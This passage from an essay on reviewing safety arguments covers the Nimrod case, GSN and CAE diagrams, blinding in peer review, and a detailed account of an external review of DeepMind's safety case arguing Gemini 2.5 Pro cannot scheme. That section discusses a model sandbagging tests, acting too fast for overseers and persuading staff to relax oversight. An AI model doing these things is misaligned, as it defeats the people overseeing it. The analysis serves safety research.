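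The GSN standard's procedure for reviewers reflects this division of labour. Reviewers first identify the argument, check its structure and ask whether the writer has explained each step clearly enough. They then judge whether the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion, and check that the evidence exists and supports the claims. The early steps are easier because the author has already drawn the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers using Assurance 2.0 found faults of form, such as undefined terms, and a central premise that rested on little more than intuition.

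GSN also allows a developer to hide part of the argument. The developer can divide a large case into modules and publish only selected goals from each one, for instance to protect trade secrets. A reviewer who receives only those goals can see those claims, but not the reasoning and evidence inside the modules.

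## Whether structured safety arguments resist rhetoric

Long before AI developers began writing safety cases, engineers knew, largely from the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006, that a safety case could miss the most important hazard.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

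The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before, that concluded it was safe. The case took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

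In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how this happened. The Ministry of Defence outsourced the whole case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks had no proper resolution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. According to the executive summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, another 30% of the hazards were "Unclassified". A reviewer who counted these entries would have known that the case was unfinished, whatever notation its writers had used.

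Haddon-Cave found a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, and several of them are cues in the sense used here. Consultants wrote at great length, partly to justify their invoices and partly to give the report a "thud factor". They used obscure language and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors examined the process rather than the substance. Several years earlier, a former railway inspector had made a similar complaint to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, testifying that auditors checked paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

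Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would stop assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York similarly advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

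### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem comes from the task itself as well as from careless work. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Anyone writing one therefore starts with the conclusion and will tend to look for evidence that supports it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the problems Leveson has identified, and notes that they closely match Haddon-Cave's.

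An engineer asked to support the claim that an aircraft's fuel system poses no unacceptable fire risk might collect maintenance records, certificates and evidence of three decades of flights without a fire. A colleague asked to explain how the aircraft could catch fire would instead look for places where fuel might meet something hot. Both are honest, but only the second has a reason to look in the bay where the Nimrod fire started. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) does not correct this difference, because the writer starts with the goal at the top and works down toward whatever will support it.

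The bias may also spread to the reviewer. In a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarized Leveson as suggesting that safety cases lead a regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator should be their adversary. Peter Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer from the bias "in spades". One participant then listed the points in dispute and identified only one as a scientific disagreement, namely whether an explicit safety argument increases confirmation bias and so makes good review harder. The participant thought opinions were compatible on another point, that safety cases cannot replace competent review and make adversarial review more necessary.

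Another objection to Leveson's paper, made in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, is that it gives far more space to the Nimrod, a single well-known failure, than to other research, and does not establish that safety cases don't work. Wilkinson points to published data from the North Sea oil and gas industry. The criticism is fair, because the Nimrod shows only that a safety case can be worthless. Finding out whether safety cases prevent accidents would require comparing industries or periods with and without them, and those usually differ in many other ways too.

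Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York and support the method, accept part of Leveson's argument. They reject the objections that rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias credible and treat the effectiveness of safety cases as an open question.

### Diagrams that impress

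Converting a paragraph to GSN removes adjectives such as "world-class", but the diagram can add persuasive cues of its own. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN charts that were yards long and warned that people are easily mesmerized by them, because "there is a false comfort in complexity". Kelly, whose thesis set out a method for drawing GSN diagrams, similarly described readers "dazzled" by coloured, hyperlinked diagrams that leave both the maker and the viewer overconfident, and pointed out that the number of boxes does not measure an argument's quality. In later work with Ibrahim Habli, he wrote of an "illusion of truth" in graphical arguments. This criticism carries some weight because it comes from people who helped to develop and spread the notation.

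Kelly gives the example of a goal that reads "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", with an arrow to the project's hazard log. The goal is well formed in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) because it is a full sentence that is either true or false. But it also replaces hundreds of separate judgments, some of them doubtful, with a single unqualified claim. If the Nimrod's safety case had contained that goal, the reviewer would have had to open the log to discover that it was false.

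A diagram may not reflect how its authors reason. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical products, prepared the same safety argument in two forms. Its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* reports that the company drew a version in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) because external auditors expected and accepted that format. To convince its own engineers, it built a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that attaches probabilities to claims, because this let them express doubt and give some sub-arguments more weight than others. This is one company's practice, but it suggests that a reviewer who asks only for GSN may receive a version drawn for auditors, without the probabilities that helped convince the engineers.

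Britain's military aviation authorities now play down the importance of the diagram in a safety case. *MASSC Issue 3*, their manual on safety cases for aircraft, says the "intellectual rigour" behind the diagram matters most, and its worked example uses one drawn in PowerPoint that does not strictly follow Goal Structuring Notation. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* likewise argues that the field does not need new notations. *MASSC Issue 3* also requires independent assurance from someone free of undue commercial pressure, or pressure from peers and superiors.

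### What an experiment would have to measure

Fallacies occur in real safety cases. Greenwell and colleagues surveyed them in 2006 and used the results to build a taxonomy for people who write and review such arguments. But a survey of errors cannot show whether a notation prevents them or helps reviewers notice them.

In a direct test, researchers would write one safety argument with known flaws as both prose and a diagram, and randomly assign each reviewer one version. They would count the flaws each group found and the sound steps each group wrongly criticized, and would also need to ask reviewers how confident they were. Suppose both groups found four of ten flaws, but the reviewers with the diagram were more confident that they had found them all. The diagram would then have worked as rhetoric, because it raised confidence without improving judgment.

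*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. It also describes an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences the structure of the argument. Even a large effect on how authors organize their claims would not show whether reviewers catch more mistakes.

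Proposed formulas for scoring confidence in a safety argument have a similar weakness. Their inventors usually support them with an example where the formula gives a plausible answer, not with a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Some of the formulas give implausible answers in other examples.

### The external review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, from April 2026, is the fullest account of a structured review of an AI safety case. DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument's two main claims are that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that, based on test results, Gemini 2.5 Pro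 lacks at least one of these abilities.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the reviewers began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

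The reviewers first studied CAE and Assurance 2.0. A week later, each read DeepMind's paper alone, without a set procedure, and wrote down their doubts. They then spent about six weeks on a structured review, in which they checked the argument against the rules of CAE, modelled the system and the ways it could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and built arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

The reviewers' pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the problems that the structured review later developed. Every reviewer saw that the case was incomplete, but how much each noticed clearly depended on their experience with AI, AI model testing and safety assurance. When the reviewers returned to their first notes at the end, they found several significant doubts that the structured review had never addressed. One was that DeepMind had asked whether the model was able to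 scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that the argument treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.

This is the best available evidence on what the structure added, and it is ambiguous. It suggests that experts find most of the problems without a formal procedure, and that a procedure can cause them to drop good questions when time is short. However, the reviewers had just spent time learning the notation, so their first reading was not a true test of reading without it. No second team reviewed the same case by ordinary means. The published account concludes that the method helped the reviewers find important concerns, but one of its authors, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create Assurance 2.0.

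### What the notation exposed

The check against CAE's rules revealed faults that a reader could miss in prose. In several places DeepMind had attached evidence directly to a claim without explaining why it supported the claim. DeepMind had also omitted the side-claims and left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers had to set their own threshold for severe harm: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

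Feakins and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues. In that template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Adelard's exception for straightforward links would hardly apply here. Someone who knows the notation can spot the missing argument without knowing anything about cyberattacks, and can then ask an expert what belongs there.

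The reviewers also compared DeepMind's diagram with its text. The paper's abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, and the text mostly limits the argument to harm through scheming. The top box of the diagram omits both the qualifier and the limit, stating that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader wording deliberately, on the assumption that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Even so, a busy reader would look first at the box with the strongest version of the claim. A notation made up of short statements, each true or false, encourages authors to drop words like "almost certainly", which are a separate part of the argument in Toulmin's model.

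The reviewers also faulted DeepMind for arguing that the model was safe if it lacked either stealth or awareness of its situation. Guidance on CAE discourages arguments of this form, because a reader often needs both parts to be confident. The reviewers argued that a stealthy model with no awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions, and that an aware model with no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. They recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacked both.

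Two reviewers then went through the argument step by step and listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind had acknowledged ten of them in its paper, such as the possibility that an AI agent could act too fast for human overseers. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it neither estimated the risk from these doubts nor explained why that risk was acceptable. Admitting a weakness can make an author seem candid, and readers may then trust the conclusion more than they should. Marking the doubts on the diagram makes this less likely, because each doubt stays attached to the claim it threatens until somebody answers it.

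### What the reviewers had to find for themselves

One box in DeepMind's diagram contains the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The argument needs this premise to conclude that an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support. When the reviewers looked for these in the paper, they found a short paragraph asserting that companies had historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs, which they judged to be an intuitive analogy.

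The notation made the premise easy to find, but the reviewers needed outside knowledge to show that it was doubtful. They cited two cases in which faulty software caused serious damage without anyone at the company having to hide anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

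The CrowdStrike example is strong, but the Knight Capital loss falls well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents count against the premise as DeepMind worded it, but because they were accidents, they don't show how often ordinary oversight would stop an employee or an AI from doing deliberate damage.

The reviewers found other weaknesses only when they read DeepMind's references. The paper cites "expert consensus" for the claim that a model would need at least basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm, and gives two sources. The reviewers concluded that the first supports the need for some awareness in deliberate scheming but sets no minimum level. The second also discusses ways a misaligned model could go wrong without such awareness, which DeepMind did not mention. A CAE diagram does not show whether a citation supports a claim fully or only in part.

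Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence with the probability ratio from Assurance 2.0. They found that this made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the results were not directly useful because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence. The published review therefore gives its judgments in words. It rates the test results as moderate support for the claim that the model does badly on these tests, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the same abilities in actual use.

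### The three counter-cases

To counter the bias Leveson described, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. The counter-cases are not meant to prove that the model will cause harm.

The first counter-case concerns the reliance on tests. The model might have done badly on purpose, and DeepMind had not ruled this out. The tests were also less independent than they appeared, since nine of the 11 tests of awareness were variations on a single task. The diagram shows a claim supported by a set of results, but a reader would have to examine the tests themselves to learn how similar they were.

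The second concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in, or what they could shut down. The reviewers added that AI agents work faster than employees and can produce more than people can check, and that staff may grow less careful as they come to trust the system.

The third argues that test results for a model cannot justify deploying it unless the developer also has sound procedures. A developer might change the model after testing it, fail to protect the testing software from the model, or overrule its safety staff under commercial pressure. Aviation and nuclear power require evidence on such matters, and the reviewers knew to ask for it because some of them had worked in safety assurance. DeepMind's diagram omitted the subject entirely, so nothing in it would have prompted the question.

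The reviewers used CAE to refine these arguments, so the notation was useful to the critics as well as the advocate. But the arguments originated in the team's own analysis. In one scenario they devised, an engineer gives a coding agent broad access to important systems, and a colleague approves a risky change that looks routine. The model causes a widespread outage without needing stealth or awareness of its situation.

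The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had published it as research. Some of the gaps, such as the lack of a formal hazard log, are less serious in a research paper. The reviewers also wrote that with close contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case for problems they found very early, and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

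### When a correct diagram costs almost nothing

Language models can draft a safety argument in GSN or CAE from test reports, correct faults that a checking tool finds, and suggest defeaters. When people had to work out each link by hand, a complete and consistent diagram was at least weak evidence that somebody at the company had thought the argument through. Reviewers can no longer infer this as readily from the diagram alone.

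The following example applies the ratio from Assurance 2.0 to invented numbers. Suppose developers with a sound case produce a correct diagram 90% of the time, and developers with an unsound case 30% of the time. A reviewer who starts 50% confident in a case should become 75% confident on seeing a correct diagram. If AI drafting raises both figures to 99%, seeing a correct diagram should leave the reviewer at 50%.

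The military safety cases that Haddon-Cave criticized had this problem before AI drafting existed. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced oversized GSN charts in back offices, and secretaries prepared some of the safety cases. A ministry with enough money could already buy a safety case that looked like a structured argument without anyone there understanding it. AI drafting lets every developer produce one cheaply.

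A diagram that takes little effort to produce can still show reviewers what needs checking. The premise about human employees would have been as easy to find, and as doubtful, if a language model had drawn the diagram. But AI drafting may hide some gaps that a human author would have left visible. An engineer who has no support for a goal may mark it as undeveloped with a hollow diamond, which a reviewer can see at a glance. A language model told to complete the diagram can instead supply a plausible side-claim and cite a report that is only loosely relevant, so the reviewer has to read the report to find the gap.

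AI critics could do some of that reading, such as the tedious work of comparing each citation with the claim it is meant to support, which the DeepMind reviewers did by hand. They would be less help with a long list of speculative doubts, since someone must still decide which ones are credible. DeepMind's paper shows that a developer can list ten serious doubts about its own argument without resolving them. If the developer and the reviewer rely on similar models, both may overlook the same hazard.

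The effort would then fall mostly on the reviewer. The DeepMind review took four person-months for a single round of comments, and a developer with an AI assistant could redraw its argument within a day. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers look for evidence that a company uses its safety case to understand the risks rather than treating it as a document to hand over. Reviewers could get such evidence by asking the engineers responsible for the model to explain a branch of the diagram in their own words, including what result would make them abandon it.

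## What hiding the author's identity changes in peer review

Templates and diagrams restrict how an advocate presents a case, but the reviewer still knows whose case it is. Most experiments on hiding the author's identity come from academic journals and conferences. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. Researchers call this status bias when a reviewer judges a paper more favourably because a prominent person wrote it.

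High scores for famous authors do not prove that reviewers are biased, because famous authors may write better papers. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an early attempt to separate bias from quality, published by Peters and Ceci in 1982. They took 12 prestigious papers, gave them invented authors at invented, obscure institutions, and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them. Editors or reviewers recognized three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But nobody re-reviewed the same papers under their real authors' names, so the journals might have rejected them under those names too.

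### A Nobel laureate and a novice

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ran the comparison that Peters and Ceci lacked. They used a finance paper by two economists at the same university. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the manuscript they received named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. The paper was not online, so reviewers could not look up its authors.

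Some invitations also named one of the authors, which affected who agreed to review. Of those who replied, 38.5% accepted when they saw Smith's name, 30.7% when they saw no name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's. The main comparison therefore uses only the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
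| Smith (laureate) | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua (novice) | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Avoiding rejection at the first review matters a great deal at this journal, which had recently published 93% of the papers it sent back for revision after that review.

The name also changed what reviewers thought of the paper's substance. Roughly 20% of reviewers who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with 35% of those who saw no name and nearly 60% of those who saw Smith's, although all had read the same data. More highly cited reviewers were no less affected. This fits the research on persuasion described earlier, in which even careful readers think more favourably about an ambiguous message when it comes from an expert.

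Inoua's disadvantage shrank when the invitation included Inoua's name, because those who still agreed to review the paper were milder judges. The disadvantage was then no longer statistically significant compared with fully anonymous review, while Smith's advantage remained.

The experiment used one paper and one pair of authors. Macmillan Learning points out that reviewers who had never heard of Inoua might have guessed from the name that the author was a person of colour, so ethnic bias may explain part of the penalty. Smith is also about as famous as an economist can be, and most authors would gain much less from showing their names.

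### Famous authors at a computer science conference

Tomkins and colleagues studied a more ordinary range of authors at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining that had always used single-blind review. For the 2017 meeting, they randomly split 242 reviewers into two groups and showed authors' names and affiliations to only one. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though 47 received only three reviews.

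Reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely than those who couldn't to recommend papers by famous authors, whom Tomkins and colleagues defined as people with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference. After adjustment for the paper's quality, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook) by 2.10. For a paper with a 30% chance of a positive review, a famous author would raise that chance to about 41%, and a top company to about 47%. Average scores were nearly the same in both groups, so names mostly affected which papers reviewers favoured, not how generous they were overall.

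The adjustment for quality is a weak point because it relied on the double-blind reviewers' scores, and the scores two reviewers gave the same paper were only loosely correlated (0.38). If famous authors' papers were better in ways those scores missed, single-blind reviewers might have favoured them for good reasons, and the calculation would have counted this as bias. *The role of author identities in peer review* also cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

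Seeing authors' names also influenced which papers reviewers asked to review. Single-blind reviewers asked for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for double-blind reviewers, and favored papers from top universities and companies. Some may have reviewed a famous author's paper because they already liked that author's work. The experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it does not show how the names affected final decisions.

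### Five planted errors

Kanu Okike and colleagues (2016) tested, among other things, whether reviewers who could see the authors' names found more or fewer mistakes. They wrote a fake manuscript about communication and safety during surgery and planted five subtle errors in it. Working with the journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, they sent it to 256 reviewers, of whom 119 completed a review. Of these, 62 saw two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons listed as the authors, and the other 57 saw no names.

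Reviewers who saw the eminent names were 19 percentage points more likely to recommend acceptance. In the Retraction Watch interview *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities*, Okike said that these reviewers also rated the methods, the results and most other aspects of the paper about one point higher on a ten-point scale.

But both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average. Okike cautioned that the errors were deliberately subtle and that reviewers might have concentrated on larger issues. Such low counts also make it hard to see any real difference between the groups. The result might have been different if the errors had been obvious or the reviewers had had more time.

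### 530 submissions reviewed both ways

Pleskac and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, studied the 600-word abstracts of 530 talks proposed for the 2018 meeting of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. At least three single-blind and three double-blind reviewers rated each abstract from 1 to 9. The study examined the ratings for bias, reliability (whether reviewers agree) and validity (whether ratings predict how good the work turns out to be).

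The results on bias were mixed. Compared with double-blind reviewers, single-blind reviewers favoured submissions with more senior coauthors and those whose first authors were doctoral students or research scientists. They also rated Asian first authors lower relative to white ones. If the conference had chosen its 108 talks by single-blind ratings alone, 19 would have had an Asian first author, compared with 29 under double-blind ratings. Male first authors got slightly higher ratings under both systems, and the gap was larger when reviewers could not see the names. These findings are tentative because, according to the supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, the differences between the two systems by gender, race and coauthors' seniority were no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

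Both systems were moderately reliable, but they agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions. That is better than chance, since two random draws of 108 abstracts from 530 would share about 20%. Not all of the disagreement should be attributed to the names. Tomkins and colleagues cite an experiment at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which two sets of reviewers judged some of the same papers in parallel. The results implied that if the committee had chosen again, it would have accepted only 38 to 64% of the same papers.

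To measure validity, the researchers had faculty and students rate the conference talks, and later checked which submissions had become journal articles. Neither kind of review rating predicted the quality of the talks, how many questions they drew or how many people attended. But only accepted submissions became talks, so this test excluded the weakest work. The publication test covered all 530 submissions, 276 of which had appeared in journals by March 2025, and the two kinds of rating were about equally good at predicting publication. Pleskac and colleagues concluded that showing reviewers the authors' names did not improve reliability or validity enough to justify the risk of favouring particular people or groups.

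### Why the results differ

The experiments showed reviewers different names and measured different outcomes. The table adds a more recent experiment, *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025), which improves on the WSDM design by assigning papers to reviewers at random within each subfield.

| Experiment | What reviewers judged | Names compared | Stand-in for true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
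| Huber and colleagues | One finance paper | Laureate, novice or none | None |
| Tomkins and colleagues | 500 conference papers | Real authors or none | Double-blind reviewers' scores |
| Okike and colleagues | One fake surgical paper | Two eminent surgeons or none | Five planted errors |
| Pleskac and colleagues | 530 abstracts | Real authors or none | Later publication; ratings of talks and posters |
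| Uchida | 657 two-page summaries | Real authors or none | Citations and publication five years later |

The largest effect comes from the most extreme contrast, between a laureate and a novice. Huber and colleagues, who made that comparison, found both a bonus for prestige and a penalty for obscurity. Okike and colleagues compared eminent names with no names, so their experiment could detect only the bonus.

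Elsewhere, hiding names has mostly lowered the scores of more established researchers without raising those of others. At the neuroscience conference that Uchida studied, papers submitted by people who were no longer students scored 6.26 out of 10 when reviewers could see the names and 5.92 when they could not. Students' papers scored almost the same either way (5.73 and 5.74). The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, switched to double-blind review in 2018. Information Matters' *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2022) reports that scores then fell for the most-cited third of research groups but did not rise for the least-cited third. This may be because reviewers already treat an unfamiliar name much like no name.

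A change in scores doesn't always change which papers are accepted. Many of the well-known groups at that conference still scored high enough to be accepted after their scores fell. At Uchida's conference, the score gap between the top 20 institutions and lower-ranked ones shrank from 0.79 to 0.54 points, but about 60% of papers were accepted, and the gap in acceptance rates did not change significantly. The smaller score gap would have mattered more at a 30% acceptance rate, because the top institutions' bonus went mainly to papers that already had high scores.

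Other experiments concern kinds of status other than fame. The journal *Functional Ecology* randomly assigned about 3,700 submissions to single-blind or double-blind review over three years. According to The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024), the journal's editors concluded that the usual system favors authors from wealthy countries and those with better English. But an experiment on short abstracts found only what its title calls *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. Reviewers may barely notice where an abstract came from, since it takes only a minute or two to read.

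### Fairer scores and better fault-finding

A fair reviewer gives the same paper the same score whoever wrote it. An accurate reviewer gives good papers higher scores than bad ones. Hiding names can make reviewers fairer without making them much more accurate, as a simple model shows. Suppose that a reviewer's score is

score = quality + bonus + error,

where quality varies between papers with a standard deviation of 1 and the reviewer's random error has a standard deviation of 1.7. Two reviewers of the same paper would then have scores that correlate at about 0.26, which is what Uchida found among reviewers who could see names. Suppose also that one paper in five has a famous author and gets a bonus of 0.5, and that famous authors' papers are no better than anyone else's.

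An author without the bonus has to write a paper half a standard deviation better to get the same score as an author with it, which is unfair. But the correlation between scores and true quality is almost the same with the bonus (0.504) as without it (0.507). This is because the bonus adds only 0.04 to the variance of the scores, while random error adds 2.89. Averaging the scores of four independent reviewers would raise the correlation much more, to about 0.75 even if all of them gave the bonus, and to 0.76 if none did.

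In Uchida's data, a paper that ranked ten percentile places higher in reviewers' scores ranked about 2.6 places higher in citations five years later, whether or not the reviewers had seen the authors' names. Hiding the names would have replaced about 30% of the papers that the conference would otherwise have accepted, but Uchida attributes most of that turnover to chance differences between reviewers. The papers selected without names were cited about as often as the others. Hiding names therefore helped students with no visible change in the quality of the papers selected.

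*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) analysed 5,027 submissions to the machine-learning conference and found that papers rejected under single-blind review were cited more than those rejected under double-blind review. This may mean that double-blind reviewers were better at identifying weak papers. But the two groups of papers came from different years in a fast-changing field, so the switch to double-blind review may not explain the difference.

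Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper contains mistakes, because a flawed paper on a popular topic can still be cited often. Boudreau notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a 2026 review of 52 published experiments, that such studies do not observe true scientific quality. The planted errors are closer to what a safety reviewer needs to find, because the experimenters knew exactly what was wrong with the manuscript.

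In that experiment, reviewers rated the paper's methods higher when it carried eminent names, but they found the same number of errors either way. They may have noticed much the same problems and been more lenient when they trusted the authors. If so, removing the names would make reviewers stricter without helping them find more errors. The blinded reviewers who rejected the surgeons' paper were arguably right, because it was flawed, but most of them could not have been relying on the planted errors, since they had missed nearly all of them.

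When Smith's name was removed from the finance paper, the share of reviewers recommending rejection rose from 23% to 48%. The stricter judgment was more accurate only if the paper was weak, which the experiment cannot establish. An author's name is also sometimes legitimate evidence about the work.

An editor or regulator who wants to find more faults would do better to change who reviews the work and what they can examine than to hide the author's identity. Boudreau concludes that reviewers' identity and expertise are the main influences on their evaluations. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case learned how similar its awareness tests were by examining them, and would have had to do the same if the report had not named DeepMind.

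## When identity leaks, and when it is evidence

Double-blind review removes the author's name from the title page, but a reviewer may still recognize the work. The reviewer may have heard the author give a talk about it, or may know of only one laboratory that uses a certain method.

### How often reviewers guess the author

In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to name an author of each paper if they thought they could. Reviewers guessed in 14 to 30% of reviews, depending on the conference, and 72 to 85% of those guesses were right about at least one author. Between 74 and 90% of all reviews therefore contained no correct guess, although some reviewers may have suspected an author without saying so.

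Anonymity looks weaker when counted by paper, because each paper had at least three reviewers. At least one reviewer guessed correctly for 25% of papers at one conference, and for 44% and 50% at the other two. Reviewers who considered themselves experts guessed more often, but were generally no more accurate.

When one conference asked reviewers how they had guessed who wrote a paper, the most common answer was its topic (75 responses), followed by references to the authors' earlier work, data or code (31). Authors can edit out revealing references, but they can't disguise the topic. Some committee members also admitted that they had been sure a colleague wrote a paper and had been wrong. A wrong guess like this biases a reviewer as much as knowing the author would, without providing any of the information that the author's real identity would.

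Many authors also post their papers online before review. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed reviewers at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and EC, a smaller one on economics and computing. Of those who replied, 36% at ICML and 42% at EC said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, and people who had searched may have been less willing to reply. Reviewers had also come across 8% of the preprints they were asked about at ICML, and 20% at EC, without deliberately searching for them. Rastogi and colleagues suggest EC's figure is higher because its research community is small and close-knit.

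Identity can leak even after professional redaction. Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, had staff remove identifying details from 1,200 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each application took two to eight hours to redact and another two to four to check. Reviewers still correctly named the applicant or research group in 21.6% of reviews of the redacted versions. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* argues that leaks will persist because scientists work in narrow niches, where their preliminary data and study designs reveal who they are.

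### Attribution by machine

Software can identify authors from among many more candidates than a person could consider. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (2022), Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues trained a neural network on the text of research papers and the names in their reference lists. They counted an answer as correct if it named any one of a paper's authors.

| Candidate authors | Average papers per author | Papers attributed correctly |
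|---|---|---|
| 7 | 472 | 96.6% |
| 49 | 320 | 90.3% |
| 2,070 | 99 | 73.4% |
| 5,292 | 25 | 56.4% |

A random guess among 2,070 authors would be right about once in 2,000 attempts. Accuracy declines down the table partly because the network had fewer papers by each author to learn from. When Bauersfeld and colleagues held the number at 25 papers per author, enlarging the pool from 226 authors to 5,292 lowered accuracy only from 62.5% to 56.4%. Prolific authors are therefore easier to identify, and a company that has published many technical reports would be too.

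Removing self-citations, the usual advice, helps only somewhat. Using reference lists alone, the network identified an author from a pool of 2,070 for 54.3% of papers. With self-citations removed, it did so for 43.3%.

Reviewers can now use language models to guess who wrote a paper, without training a network of their own. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave language models only a paper's title and abstract and a list of five possible authors. When all five worked on similar topics, the better model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. It reached 69% when the four wrong candidates came from random fields.

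Twenty graduate researchers who tried the harder task were right only 11% of the time, which is below chance. This suggests that the wrong candidates misled them, so chance is a safer baseline than human performance for judging the models. The models also needed the shortlist, because their answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse when they were asked to name an author without one.

Both models had training data that ended in 2023, and neither could search the web. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) gave an AI agent full internet access and asked it to identify people from their pseudonymous profiles and conversations. It identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, matching what a dedicated human investigator would need hours to do.

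### A safety case with the name removed

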